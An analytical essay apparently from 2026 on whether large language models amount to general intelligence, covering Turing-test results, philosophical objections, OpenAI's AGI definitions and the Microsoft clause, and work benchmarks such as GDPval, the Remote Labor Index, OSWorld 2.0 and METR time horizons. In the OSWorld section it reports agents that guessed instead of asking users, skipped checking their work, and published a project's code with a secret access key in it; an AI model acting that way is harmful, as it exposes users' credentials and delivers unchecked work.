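*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes the experiment in which GPT-4.5 did so well. (Bergen here is Benjamin Bergen, a cognitive scientist, not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the comment.) Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

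In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen. After up to five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the person. Each participant played eight games, four as the interrogator and four as the person being questioned. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over about four minutes.

The AI systems were GPT-4.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, the older GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. The researchers told every LLM to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games, they also told GPT-4.5 or Llama to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose this persona after testing five prompts and seven models. The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI as the human.

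| System | All games | Undergraduates | Prolific |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human in 73% of its games, whereas guessing would give 50%. Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen later ran 396 games of 15 minutes each, with 205 new participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used its successor, GPT-5, with the same persona. Interrogators picked GPT-5 in 59% of its games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

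Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence directly. In the five-minute games, 61% of interrogations included small talk, and only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by the witness's style of writing. Not knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was human, so a model did well partly by hiding what it knew. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear humanlike but are less able to work out for themselves what that would take.

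The bottom two rows of the table support this reading. GPT-4o could write working code and explain calculus, and ELIZA could do neither, yet interrogators mistook them for people about equally often. A test on which these two score about the same is a poor measure of breadth or depth. Jones and Bergen respond to the charge that models pass by using simple tricks by noting that a model has to seem more human than the actual person it is compared with. That is a fair point, but seeming human is still a narrow achievement. The comment's argument therefore depends almost entirely on the expert tier.

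### Objections the comment anticipates

The best-known objection is that LLMs are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them and so must fail at truly new problems. According to Vannacci's *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, the comment's evidence includes solutions to new mathematical problems and the transfer of skills between distant fields.

Several commenters on Leiter Reports object in statistical terms that LLMs can interpolate but not extrapolate. Someone who has timed a kettle with one cup of water and with five can estimate the time for three cups by interpolation, but estimating it for a swimming pool would be extrapolation. Another commenter, citing a paper by LeCun and others, answers that this distinction fails when the data have very many dimensions. Suppose a model has seen 1,000 houses, each described by 2,000 independent measurements.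 A new house has only a 0.2% chance of falling outside the range seen so far on any one measurement, but a 98% chance of doing so on at least one, so almost every new house counts as extrapolation in this sense. This shows that "LLMs only interpolate" is too vague to settle anything. But it doesn't show that LLMs can cope with a new kind of problem, because the example only involves new cases of a familiar kind.

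New mathematics is better evidence, though in February it was weaker than it sounded. Leiter Reports quotes a paper on AI solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to the paper, four earlier AI solutions announced as new were already in the literature, and the right expert could easily have solved any of the problems in the paper's own study. Experts in the field had failed to solve the Navier–Stokes problem for decades, so a correct proof would be much harder to dismiss as a recombination of known answers.

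A related objection is that LLMs have no model of the world. The comment replies that having one requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different, such as whether a glass that broke on tiles would have broken on carpet. Ali Hasan points out on Daily Nous that this conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room, which the comment doesn't address. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The man could give correct answers about glasses and carpets, but Searle would say the man understood none of them.

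The comment's standard is reasonable for judging what a system can do, as long as the questions are unusual enough. A commenter on Leiter Reports says that the statistician Gary Smith asked the leading models to draw a possum and label its body parts. They drew the possum well but placed the labels almost at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot. Another commenter blames the way developers connect image software to language models, and expects developers to fix the problem within one to three years. Whatever the cause, the mistake shows that a model can describe an ear correctly and still fail to locate one in a drawing.

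The comment answers the objection that general intelligence needs a body by arguing that we would credit an alien with general intelligence even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that physical disability did not diminish Stephen Hawking's intelligence. Will Conner replies on Daily Nous that critics think intelligence depends on acting, getting feedback and adapting, not that bodies are special in themselves. Hawking had done all three, including by walking about and handling things as a child. His case shows that someone can keep general intelligence without much movement, but not that a system can acquire it without ever acting in the world.

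Daniel Story objects instead that the comment defines general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, yet calls it anthropocentric bias to count tasks that need a body. The simplest fix is to explicitly exclude physical tasks from the definition, as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

The comment concedes that LLMs don't form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user sets a task. It argues that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, since an Oracle of Delphi that gave accurate answers only when asked would still be intelligent. A commenter on Leiter Reports objects that nobody has specified the task in a really new situation, and that if the user has to decide what is worth doing, the general intelligence belongs to the user.

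This objection fails to distinguish choosing a purpose from working out the steps towards it. A lawyer who never chooses her own cases can still be brilliant, but not if she has to be told to check the deadline and then to ring the witness. The Oracle is a good answer to the demand that a system choose its own purposes, but it doesn't answer the demand that a system work out the steps for a purpose someone else has given it. Current models do set themselves some intermediate steps, and the open question is how long they can continue without help.

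LLMs also need far more data than children do. The comment replies that someone who took ten years to become a chess master plays just as well as someone who took one. That is true of chess, but if both then took up Go, the faster learner would probably get good at it years sooner. The reply therefore works for depth but not for breadth, for the reasons Chollet gave. Astra's quick mastery of unfamiliar games, which came seven months later, would have been a better reply.

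Finally, critics point out that LLMs "hallucinate", or state falsehoods confidently. The comment answers that people have false memories and cognitive biases too. Elisa Freschi, on Daily Nous, says that the machines' mistakes are of a different kind. Another reader there says this matters because a professor can usually tell you roughly where their knowledge ends, while a model's errors are much harder to predict. Human error shows that intelligence can coexist with mistakes, but it doesn't show that models can recognize when they are likely to be wrong, which is a separate ability.

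### Whether the mechanism matters

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a reply they published in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that the comment they were answering mistakes performance on individual tasks for general intelligence. They argue that "AGI" originally meant robust competence in new situations, and that current systems still depend on people to set tasks and correct results. They also cite economic evidence that AI has had only modest effects.

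Their accusation that the comment redefines AGI is only partly fair. "Almost all cognitive tasks" is close to Legg's "virtually all cognitive tasks", which Marcus also rejected. The larger disagreement is about what evidence would show that a system meets the definition.

Their main argument about evidence is that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, researchers trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the pigeons then sorted pictures they had never seen. Nobody concludes from this that pigeons can reason about people. But the pigeons had only one skill, which a single trained habit easily explains. It is much harder to find a comparably simple explanation for a system that can draft a contract, debug a program and explain a proof.

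A more recent experiment compared how people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdicts, but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently even when warned that the evidence was uncertain. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this as proof that different processes can produce matching outputs, and it does show that. But the researchers found the difference by examining more of the models' behaviour, so the lesson is to test confidence as well as verdicts. That lesson is compatible with the comment's argument.

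Quattrociocchi and colleagues go too far when they write that similar behaviour alone gives no insight into the underlying processes. They also say that general intelligence would presumably produce strong benchmark results. If so, and if systems without general intelligence are less likely to produce such results, then strong results are some evidence of it.

In his letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects that the comment treats people and machines as equal black boxes, judged by their outputs. He argues that we don't fully know how human minds produce behaviour, so attributing intelligence to them is the best explanation we have. But engineers built LLMs and know that they work by statistical optimisation of the next token, which he thinks already explains what they do. In his view, to establish AGI, someone would have to show behaviour that this known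 mechanism can't fully explain.

No computer could meet this requirement, because everything a computer does can be fully explained by its mechanism. Vannacci's reasoning also implies, strangely, that we would have less reason to call each other intelligent if neuroscientists worked out exactly how the brain produces speech.

Knowing how engineers trained a model also doesn't tell us how it reaches a particular answer. Natural selection produced the human brain, but to explain how Ann solved a crossword, we need to describe what she knows and how she reasons. Training now goes beyond predicting the next token in existing text. One commenter on Leiter Reports notes that developers now let models practise on many problems and reward correct answers. Leon Bergen told Erika Johnson that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

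Vannacci is right that what we know about a system's origins should affect what we infer from its behaviour. The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes this case better on Daily Nous. We can usually tell at a glance that an apple in a shop grew on a tree. If we knew that many people had worked hard to make convincing fake apples, a glance would no longer be enough. LLMs learned from human writing, so fluent, thoughtful-sounding text is weaker evidence of thought in an LLM than in a stranger. This is a good reason to demand more evidence from machines than from people, and it weakens the comment's case for holding both to the same standard. But a fake apple doesn't have seeds that grow into apple trees, and hard enough tests can likewise distinguish thought from an imitation of it.

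Maudlin also imagines a computer that answers every possible typed message from an enormous look-up table. It would behave like an intelligent person without being intelligent, which disproves any definition of intelligence as behaviour alone. The thought experiment is less useful as a guide to real machines, because the table would be too large to build. With 30 symbols on the keyboard, there are about 10¹⁴⁸ possible messages of 100 characters, and the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin says that size is beside the point, and that LLMs prove an unintelligent system can produce such behaviour without being larger than the universe. That argument assumes LLMs are unintelligent, which is what the two sides disagree about.

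Feser thinks no evidence from behaviour could settle whether AI is intelligent. He compares AI to the stage magicians Penn and Teller. We don't weigh real magic against trickery as explanations of their act, because we know their methods can only simulate magic. In his view, computers respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so better results only make the simulation more convincing.

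The analogy works for some activities and not others. A simulated storm doesn't wet anyone, but a simulated addition gives the right sum, and a mathematician can check and use a machine's proof whether or not the machine understood it. One of Feser's readers asks whether Feser thinks there is any behaviour that computers will never manage. If there is none, his objection is about whether machines understand. The comment he is criticizing could be wrong about understanding and still be right that LLMs have the range of abilities it describes.

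Feser also calls the definition circular, because it explains intelligence in terms of "cognitive tasks", which usually means tasks that need intelligence. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but listing the tasks or faculties, as Burnell and colleagues do, would fix the problem. Feser himself defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. Critics and defenders of LLMs would still have to agree on how to tell when something is doing that.

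### From "general intelligence" to "AGI"

*Turing cycles* (2026), a post on a philosophy blog, objects more to the question than to the argument. Chen and colleagues begin with general intelligence and slip into talking about AGI, a term that people often use for superintelligence and that brings to mind the robots of *Star Wars* and *Star Trek*. Their comment separates AGI from superintelligence, but a reader who sees only the headline may miss the distinction. The post says that the field adopted "AGI" recently, after marketing had stretched "AI" to cover ordinary machine learning. The term is older than that, and Chen and colleagues are entitled to use it in its original sense, though doing so in 2026 invites misunderstanding.

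The post's other objection is that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag" of related abilities rather than one thing, so the answer to the headline's question is yes in one sense and no in another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's category of "savant" AI, which fits this description because it is superhuman at some things and far below people at others. The psychologist Steven Pinker, writing about much earlier models, suspected that talk of AGI came from astonishment at what they could do rather than from any analysis of what AGI would be. The comment does offer an analysis, but if intelligence is a grab bag, the argument also needs a reason to think that these abilities occur together in machines as they do in people.

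### One general ability or many trained ones

Most of the dispute therefore depends on how the models manage so many tasks. Training may have given them a general ability that they can apply even to unfamiliar tasks, or a vast number of separate abilities, each useful only for tasks like those it was learned from. A phrasebook with a million phrases would serve a tourist almost as well as knowing the language, until the tourist needed a sentence that wasn't in it.

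Both explanations predict success on familiar kinds of test, so more of it can't show which is right. Suppose that on kinds of task absent from training, a system with a general ability would succeed 80% of the time and one with many trained abilities 30% of the time. If the results are independent, four successes in five attempts multiply the odds in favour of a general ability by about 14, while a hundred successes on tasks where both explanations predict the same result leave the odds unchanged. The percentages are invented, but they show why the length of the comment's list of achievements matters less than how far each achievement was from anything in the training data. Outsiders usually can't find that out, but developers could by leaving a whole field out of training and then testing the model on it.

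The way models fail is also evidence of what they have learned. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a medical study in which models kept answering correctly when key information was missing, but their answers became unstable when the questions changed slightly. A student who answers a question about an X-ray correctly without seeing it has probably learned how to pass the exam rather than how to practise medicine. The way a failure is fixed is evidence too. If developers fix the possum problem by training the model on thousands of labelled pictures of animals, and it then also labels bicycles and circuit boards correctly, it has probably learned something general about labels and pictures. If it needs thousands more examples to label bicycles, it has probably learned only to label animals.

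Researchers can also look for general procedures inside the models. A commenter on Leiter Reports gives the example of the induction head, a small mechanism in LLMs that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow it again. This works even for patterns that were not in the training data, so it is a general procedure rather than a stored answer, though a very simple one. The evidence of general ability would be much stronger if researchers found the same internal procedures at work when a model reasoned about contracts, chemistry and carpentry, and if disabling them damaged all three. The commenter thinks that models have mastered some real parts of generalisable intelligence and barely started on others, which suggests that the answer may differ from one ability to another.

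Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs the blog, says that LLMs decide legal cases more like law students than like judges, because they learn from published opinions, which often leave out the judges' political or economic reasons. Another commenter answers that this shows ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence, since nobody has given the models the missing information. To test this, a model and a new law clerk could follow the same court for a year, with the same access to its hearings and results, and predict each decision in advance. If the clerk learned to anticipate rulings that the published reasons don't explain and the model kept predicting from legal doctrine alone, missing information would not explain the difference.

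## Measuring AI against paid work

An employer has little reason to care whether a system has one general ability or many trained ones, as long as the work gets done. OpenAI's 2018 Charter likewise defined AGI by the work it can do, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". None of the definition's four conditions refers to memory, reasoning or learning.

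### What the Charter requires

A highly autonomous system works without someone constantly watching it, so the playlist transfer that Halperin had to supervise would not count. The word "highly" still allows the supervision that most employees get, such as a weekly meeting with a manager.

A model whose reports were only as good as an accountant's would not outperform the accountant. The Charter doesn't specify whether a system has to outperform typical workers or the best ones, which is much harder. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's definition at their "Exceptional" level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults. It is also unclear whether a system outperforms people if its work is slightly worse but costs a hundredth as much.

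Whether a system outperforms people at "most" paid work depends on whether one counts jobs or wages. In an economy of 60 clerks who earn $30,000 each and 40 surgeons who earn $100,000 each, a system that outperformed every clerk and no surgeon would cover 60% of the jobs but only 31% of the wages.

Economically valuable work includes physical jobs such as bricklaying and nursing, but not unpaid work such as looking after one's own parents. The value of work also changes once machines can do it. When software keeps a firm's books for a few dollars a month, bookkeeping is a smaller part of the economy than it was when clerks did it by hand. A system could therefore reduce the value of every job it mastered and never be able to do "most" economically valuable work, unless the measure used a fixed list of jobs and wages from a particular date.

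According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that Altman published in April 2026 focus more on the present and less on a future AGI than OpenAI's Charter did.

### The clause in the Microsoft contract

For several years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. The two companies therefore needed a more exact definition of AGI than the one in OpenAI's Charter. Willison (2026) follows the wording of the clause from 2019 onwards in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

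The $100 billion profit test that The Information reported comes from a 2023 agreement. According to documents OpenAI gave investors, the figure was roughly the maximum total profit its earliest investors were entitled to. It therefore came from a limit on investors' returns, not from a view about intelligence. The test also makes AGI depend on prices and competitors. If two companies had identical models but one faced a rival that gave its model away, only the other company might qualify as having AGI.

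TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* explains that OpenAI alone could trigger the clause until October 2025. Under a new agreement that month, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would also keep its rights to models and products until 2032 even if AGI was declared, including rights to models built after AGI. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, the panel's verification would still end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless those rights had already expired in 2030.

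In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but two months later they dropped the link to AGI. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the clause no longer applied. Brockman said in September that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, which supports their conclusion.

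### GDPval: comparing single pieces of work

OpenAI's researchers have also tried to measure economically valuable work directly. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector they chose the occupations that earn the most in total, keeping only those in which at least 60% of the work is digital. This gave 44 occupations, which together earn about $3 trillion a year. The digital requirement excludes bricklaying and much of what nurses do, so even a perfect score would not show that AI can do that work.

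Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's product with the human one without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71% of the time, so scores would be noisy even for a model exactly as good as the professionals.

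The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, and GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0%. Both are 2025 models, and newer ones have almost certainly improved on these results. Other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses and most often rated its work acceptable but worse than the human's. They rated about 29% of the losses bad or catastrophic. About 3% were catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

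GDPval also shows how much of a model's speed disappears when someone has to check its work. Suppose an expert lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task herself if the model's version isn't good enough. Her expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H,

where M is the model's time, R is her review time, w is the model's win rate and H is the time she would take alone. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109 minutes and H was 404 minutes, which gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than the expert, but using it this way would make her only 1.12 times faster. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, she would have finished sooner without it.

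The formula understates the model's usefulness in one respect, because an expert can often repair a flawed draft instead of starting again. But it also leaves out the cost of a catastrophic mistake that she fails to notice, which has the opposite effect.

Each GDPval task also comes with its full context in the prompt, whereas an employee often has to find out what the boss wants and where the figures are. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, because it struggled to work out the missing context.

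### The Remote Labor Index: delivering a whole project

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested models on complete freelance projects. Hendrycks also co-wrote this paper, which came from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. The researchers hired 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work. After checking these, they kept 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, game development, product design and video production. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The average project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633.

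Three evaluators judged, by majority vote, whether each AI attempt met the brief as well as the freelancer's version did and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects. GPT-5 passed on 1.7%, or about four projects, which were worth $1,180 out of a possible $143,991.

Many of the failures fell far short. Evaluators found that about 46% of the AI products were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files, with some products in more than one group. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had wanted eight minutes. In other projects, the same house looked different from one drawing to the next. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and simple data graphics.

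Mazeika and colleagues think a very high score on the index would be evidence of generality. Calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, but they couldn't do the jobs those people took next. A system that could do all present remote work, without having trained narrowly for the test, would probably have the general skills to learn new work as it arose. This argument is reasonable, but a system could pass the whole test and still be bad at dealing with people, because the index leaves out tutoring, project management and other work that requires talking to a client or working on a team.

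### Why GPT-5 looked so different on the two tests

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the model produces | One work product | Everything a freelance client ordered |
| Typical work | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | Designs, 3D models, audio, video and games |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| What judges decide | Which product is better | Whether a client would accept the AI's version |
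| Time per judgement | Over an hour | 11.4 minutes |
| GPT-5's result | 39.0% | 1.7% |

Someone who read only one of these results might think GPT-5 was close to replacing professionals (from GDPval) or almost useless for paid work (from the other).

The scoring rules explain little of the gap between the two tests, and may even make it look smaller than it is. A GDPval product can lose to an expert's and still be good enough to use. GPT-5 lost or tied 61% of its comparisons, and experts thought about 29% of the losses they reviewed were unfit for use. If that sample was typical, at most 18% of GPT-5's GDPval products were unusable. If usability were the standard, GPT-5 would have scored about 82% on GDPval and still very little on the other test.

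Most of the difference probably comes from the work itself. Projects have more parts, and a client can reject a whole project because one part is wrong. If a model gets each part right 82% of the time and the failures are independent, it will get all 20 parts of a project right only about 2% of the time. That happens to be near GPT-5's actual result, but the calculation ignores a second difference. Freelance projects often need the model to judge how something looks, sounds or moves, and GPT-5 was much better with text. Testing a model on long projects with only documents, and on short tasks with only video and 3D design, could separate the two causes.

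Mazeika and colleagues sensibly treat GDPval as evidence that AI can help professionals with tasks common to many occupations, such as writing and web research, and their own index as a measure of whether AI can take over an entire project.

### What Astra's scores mean

OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These newer tests resemble work, and a failure means something different in each.

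*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 108 tasks that an agent carries out on a simulated computer. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It must read the company's policy, find the receipts in an email account and the charges in a bank account, and look up the employee's details in an old report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent gets partial credit for those it meets.

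Astra's 72.6% includes partial credit, so it doesn't mean that Astra finished 72.6% of the tasks. It could in principle have finished that many and got nowhere with the rest, or completed about 73% of every task and finished none. Earlier models finished far fewer tasks than their partial scores might suggest:

| Model | Score with partial credit | Tasks fully completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
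| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% |

Astra's completion rate is probably higher than these but well below 72.6%. Missing one checkpoint may matter little if it concerns the format of a date, but it can also mean the employee doesn't get her money. The earlier models could click, type and write code well enough, but they failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. Some also did harm, for example by publishing a project's code with a secret access key still in it.

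OpenAI estimates that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 1,500 tasks from projects that experts had already completed in 55 fields, from finance to manufacturing. Many tasks have a condition that the work must meet to receive any credit. For example, if an agent writes instructions for a cutting machine that would make the tool collide with something, it scores zero however accurate the rest of the design is. This scoring is harsher than OSWorld 2.0's, and rightly so, because a cutting path that is only mostly safe is unusable.

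How impressive 59.3% is depends on which tasks and which measure it refers to. When the paper appeared, GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, was one of the strongest combinations of model and harness. It averaged 64.7% on the easiest of three groups of tasks, 36.0% on the middle group and 11.2% on the hardest, but it earned full marks on only 24.0% of tasks overall and on none in the hardest group. A result of 59.3% would therefore be a very large improvement if it were the share of tasks with full marks, but a lower score than GPT-5.5's if it were the average on the easiest group alone.

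The failures of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, suggest that specialist knowledge was a larger obstacle than operating the computer. Sun and colleagues attributed about three quarters of these failures to misunderstanding the task or approaching it wrongly. Agents often wrote a quick script where an expert would have used the profession's usual software.

AutomationBench covers routine office administration. *ShellBench* (2026), which introduces a different benchmark, describes AutomationBench as 600 public workflows across 47 simulated business applications, with company rules to follow and misleading records to avoid. A program checks the records after the agent has finished, so an agent that filled in a refund form perfectly could still fail by refunding the wrong one of two customers called J. Smith. Astra, which scored 41.4%, could be very useful to a clerk who checks each refund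 before the money goes out, but a liability to a firm that lets it work unsupervised. The Charter's condition of autonomy concerns unsupervised work.

### How long a task a model can manage

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It estimates how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success, which falls as the human time *t* rises:

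p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here β sets how steeply the curve falls, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a person, not how long the model runs. If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the model has a 67% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

METR's horizon estimates have risen quickly. In its January 2026 table, GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The point where a model's success curve crosses 50% is hard to locate when the model succeeds at nearly every task. A very high horizon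 therefore shows that a model exceeds the test's range, but not by how much.

A long horizon mainly shows endurance. To finish a software task that takes a person two days, a model has to maintain a plan through hundreds of steps and recover from its mistakes, which is an important part of most jobs. But software suits language models unusually well because the work is all text and the model can run a program to see whether it works. A model with a 16-hour horizon in software may fail at a ten-minute task in another field.

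Results on OSWorld 2.0 show roughly how large this difference can be. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks. Its successor, Opus 4.7, fully completed less than a quarter of the OSWorld tasks that take people under 45 minutes, and none of those that take longer than 163 minutes. Its success rate was below 50% at every task length the paper reports, so its horizon on this kind of work would be well under an hour. The comparison is rough because OSWorld 2.0 counts a task as complete only if the agent meets every checkpoint, but stricter scoring is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

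### Engineering without research judgement

Some valuable work has no checklist. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data a model receives has changed from the data it was prepared for. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

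The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Most of the researchers' collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. People intervened three times, to repair a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day, and tell the agents to rewrite papers that were almost impossible to follow.

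Both reviewers rejected the results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with hypotheses much like the authors' own, then abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Its failed experiments were too limited to show that the ideas were wrong. Both agents also asked AI reviewers for criticism, and the AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing their experiments.

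The study has clear weaknesses. Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The authors had spent months on their papers, and nobody tested what a human researcher could do in six days. But a shortage of time or money doesn't explain the results well, since both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent. The researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and saw nearly all the same failures. They did not test Astra, so the study is evidence about the models available just before it.

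The usefulness of current AI systems is also good evidence that a system can carry out the tasks in a job without being able to decide which tasks are worth doing. A research group could gain a great deal from an assistant that builds and runs any experiment within hours, but it would still need someone to choose the experiments and decide when to give up on an idea.

### A task, a project and a job

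One task in a property manager's job is turning a year of rent payments into a statement for the flat's owner. The request is clear, the figures are in a file, and an accountant can tell whether the statement is right. GDPval consists largely of tasks like this.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on projects like getting an empty flat ready for a new tenant. The manager has to budget for repairs, draw a floor plan, edit a video tour, and write an advertisement and a lease, all of which must be consistent. If the floor plan shows two bedrooms and the advertisement lists three, the owner will send the work back. The index leaves out the manager's phone calls to the owner and the plumber.

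A property manager who looks after 40 flats for years learns which tenants pay late but always pay, and which plumber reliably turns up. She notices that three complaints about damp probably come from one leaking roof. Nobody asks her to investigate the roof, because nobody else has noticed the connection. She also has to answer to the owner if she is wrong. None of the tests in this section covers this kind of work, although OSWorld 2.0 comes closer than most by changing tasks while the agent is working.

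A model that is good at the manager's tasks can therefore have a small or a large effect on her job. Suppose she spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on documents. If a model makes her 1.12 times faster at them, as the GDPval formula gives for GPT-5, she saves about two hours a week. If she could trust its work without checking it, she would save nearly all 20. Better models should move her savings from two hours towards 20, but she would still have to do the other 20 hours of work, so the owner would still need a manager.

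The Charter's definition doesn't specify whether "most economically valuable work" means most tasks or most jobs. A model could outperform professionals at most of their individual tasks while a person still chose each task and combined the results. That person would supply much of the autonomy, so "highly autonomous" makes more sense as a requirement about jobs. On that reading, no win rate on GDPval could show that a system had met OpenAI's definition.

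## The argument that broad usefulness is enough

Some people who say that AGI has arrived would accept most of these results on paid work. They know that agents make a mess of long projects and that someone has to check their output, but they think the label fits anyway because the systems are already useful for so many things. At its strongest, their argument runs:

1. People wanted AGI for what it could do, and the word "general" distinguished it from programs that could do only one thing.
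2. Current agents do a wide range of work that until recently only people could do.
3. Nothing of practical importance depends on what these agents still can't do.
4. So current agents are AGI.

The first premise has some precedent. Gubrud's 1997 definition was partly about what people could use such systems for. The older tests that the AGI Society lists include the Nilsson Employment Test, which measures whether machines can do the jobs people ordinarily do.

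Ethan Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, November 2026) gives good recent evidence for the second premise. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, set Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a series of unrelated jobs, none of which a chess program could have started. It turned a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console, although he could find no public instructions for this. It planned a business that would tell equipment sales reps about park and water projects before they went out to bid, and it read the public agendas of 201 local governments for the first issue. It also built a website version of a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and wrote a paper on how filing fees affect the number of new companies.

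Mollick's verdict was still only "almost" AGI, even though his definition left out physical work and dealing with people. The first version of the website was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable fixed such problems within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed them out. The paper grew to 182 pages because Fable added a new analysis for every criticism and never cut anything. Fable did a wide range of work, but Mollick supplied some of the judgement.

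### Definition or evidence

Suppose someone says her car is fast because it always gets her to work on time. She may mean only that it is quick enough for her commute, and then no speedometer reading would prove her wrong. Or she may think her punctuality shows that the car has a high top speed, which assumes that a slow car would have made her late.

People who call current systems AGI because they are useful may be defining AGI as AI that is useful for a wide range of work. Under that definition, no fact about generality can refute their claim. But people who ask whether AGI has arrived often want to know how a system would cope with work that nobody has tried it on, and the claim doesn't answer that question.

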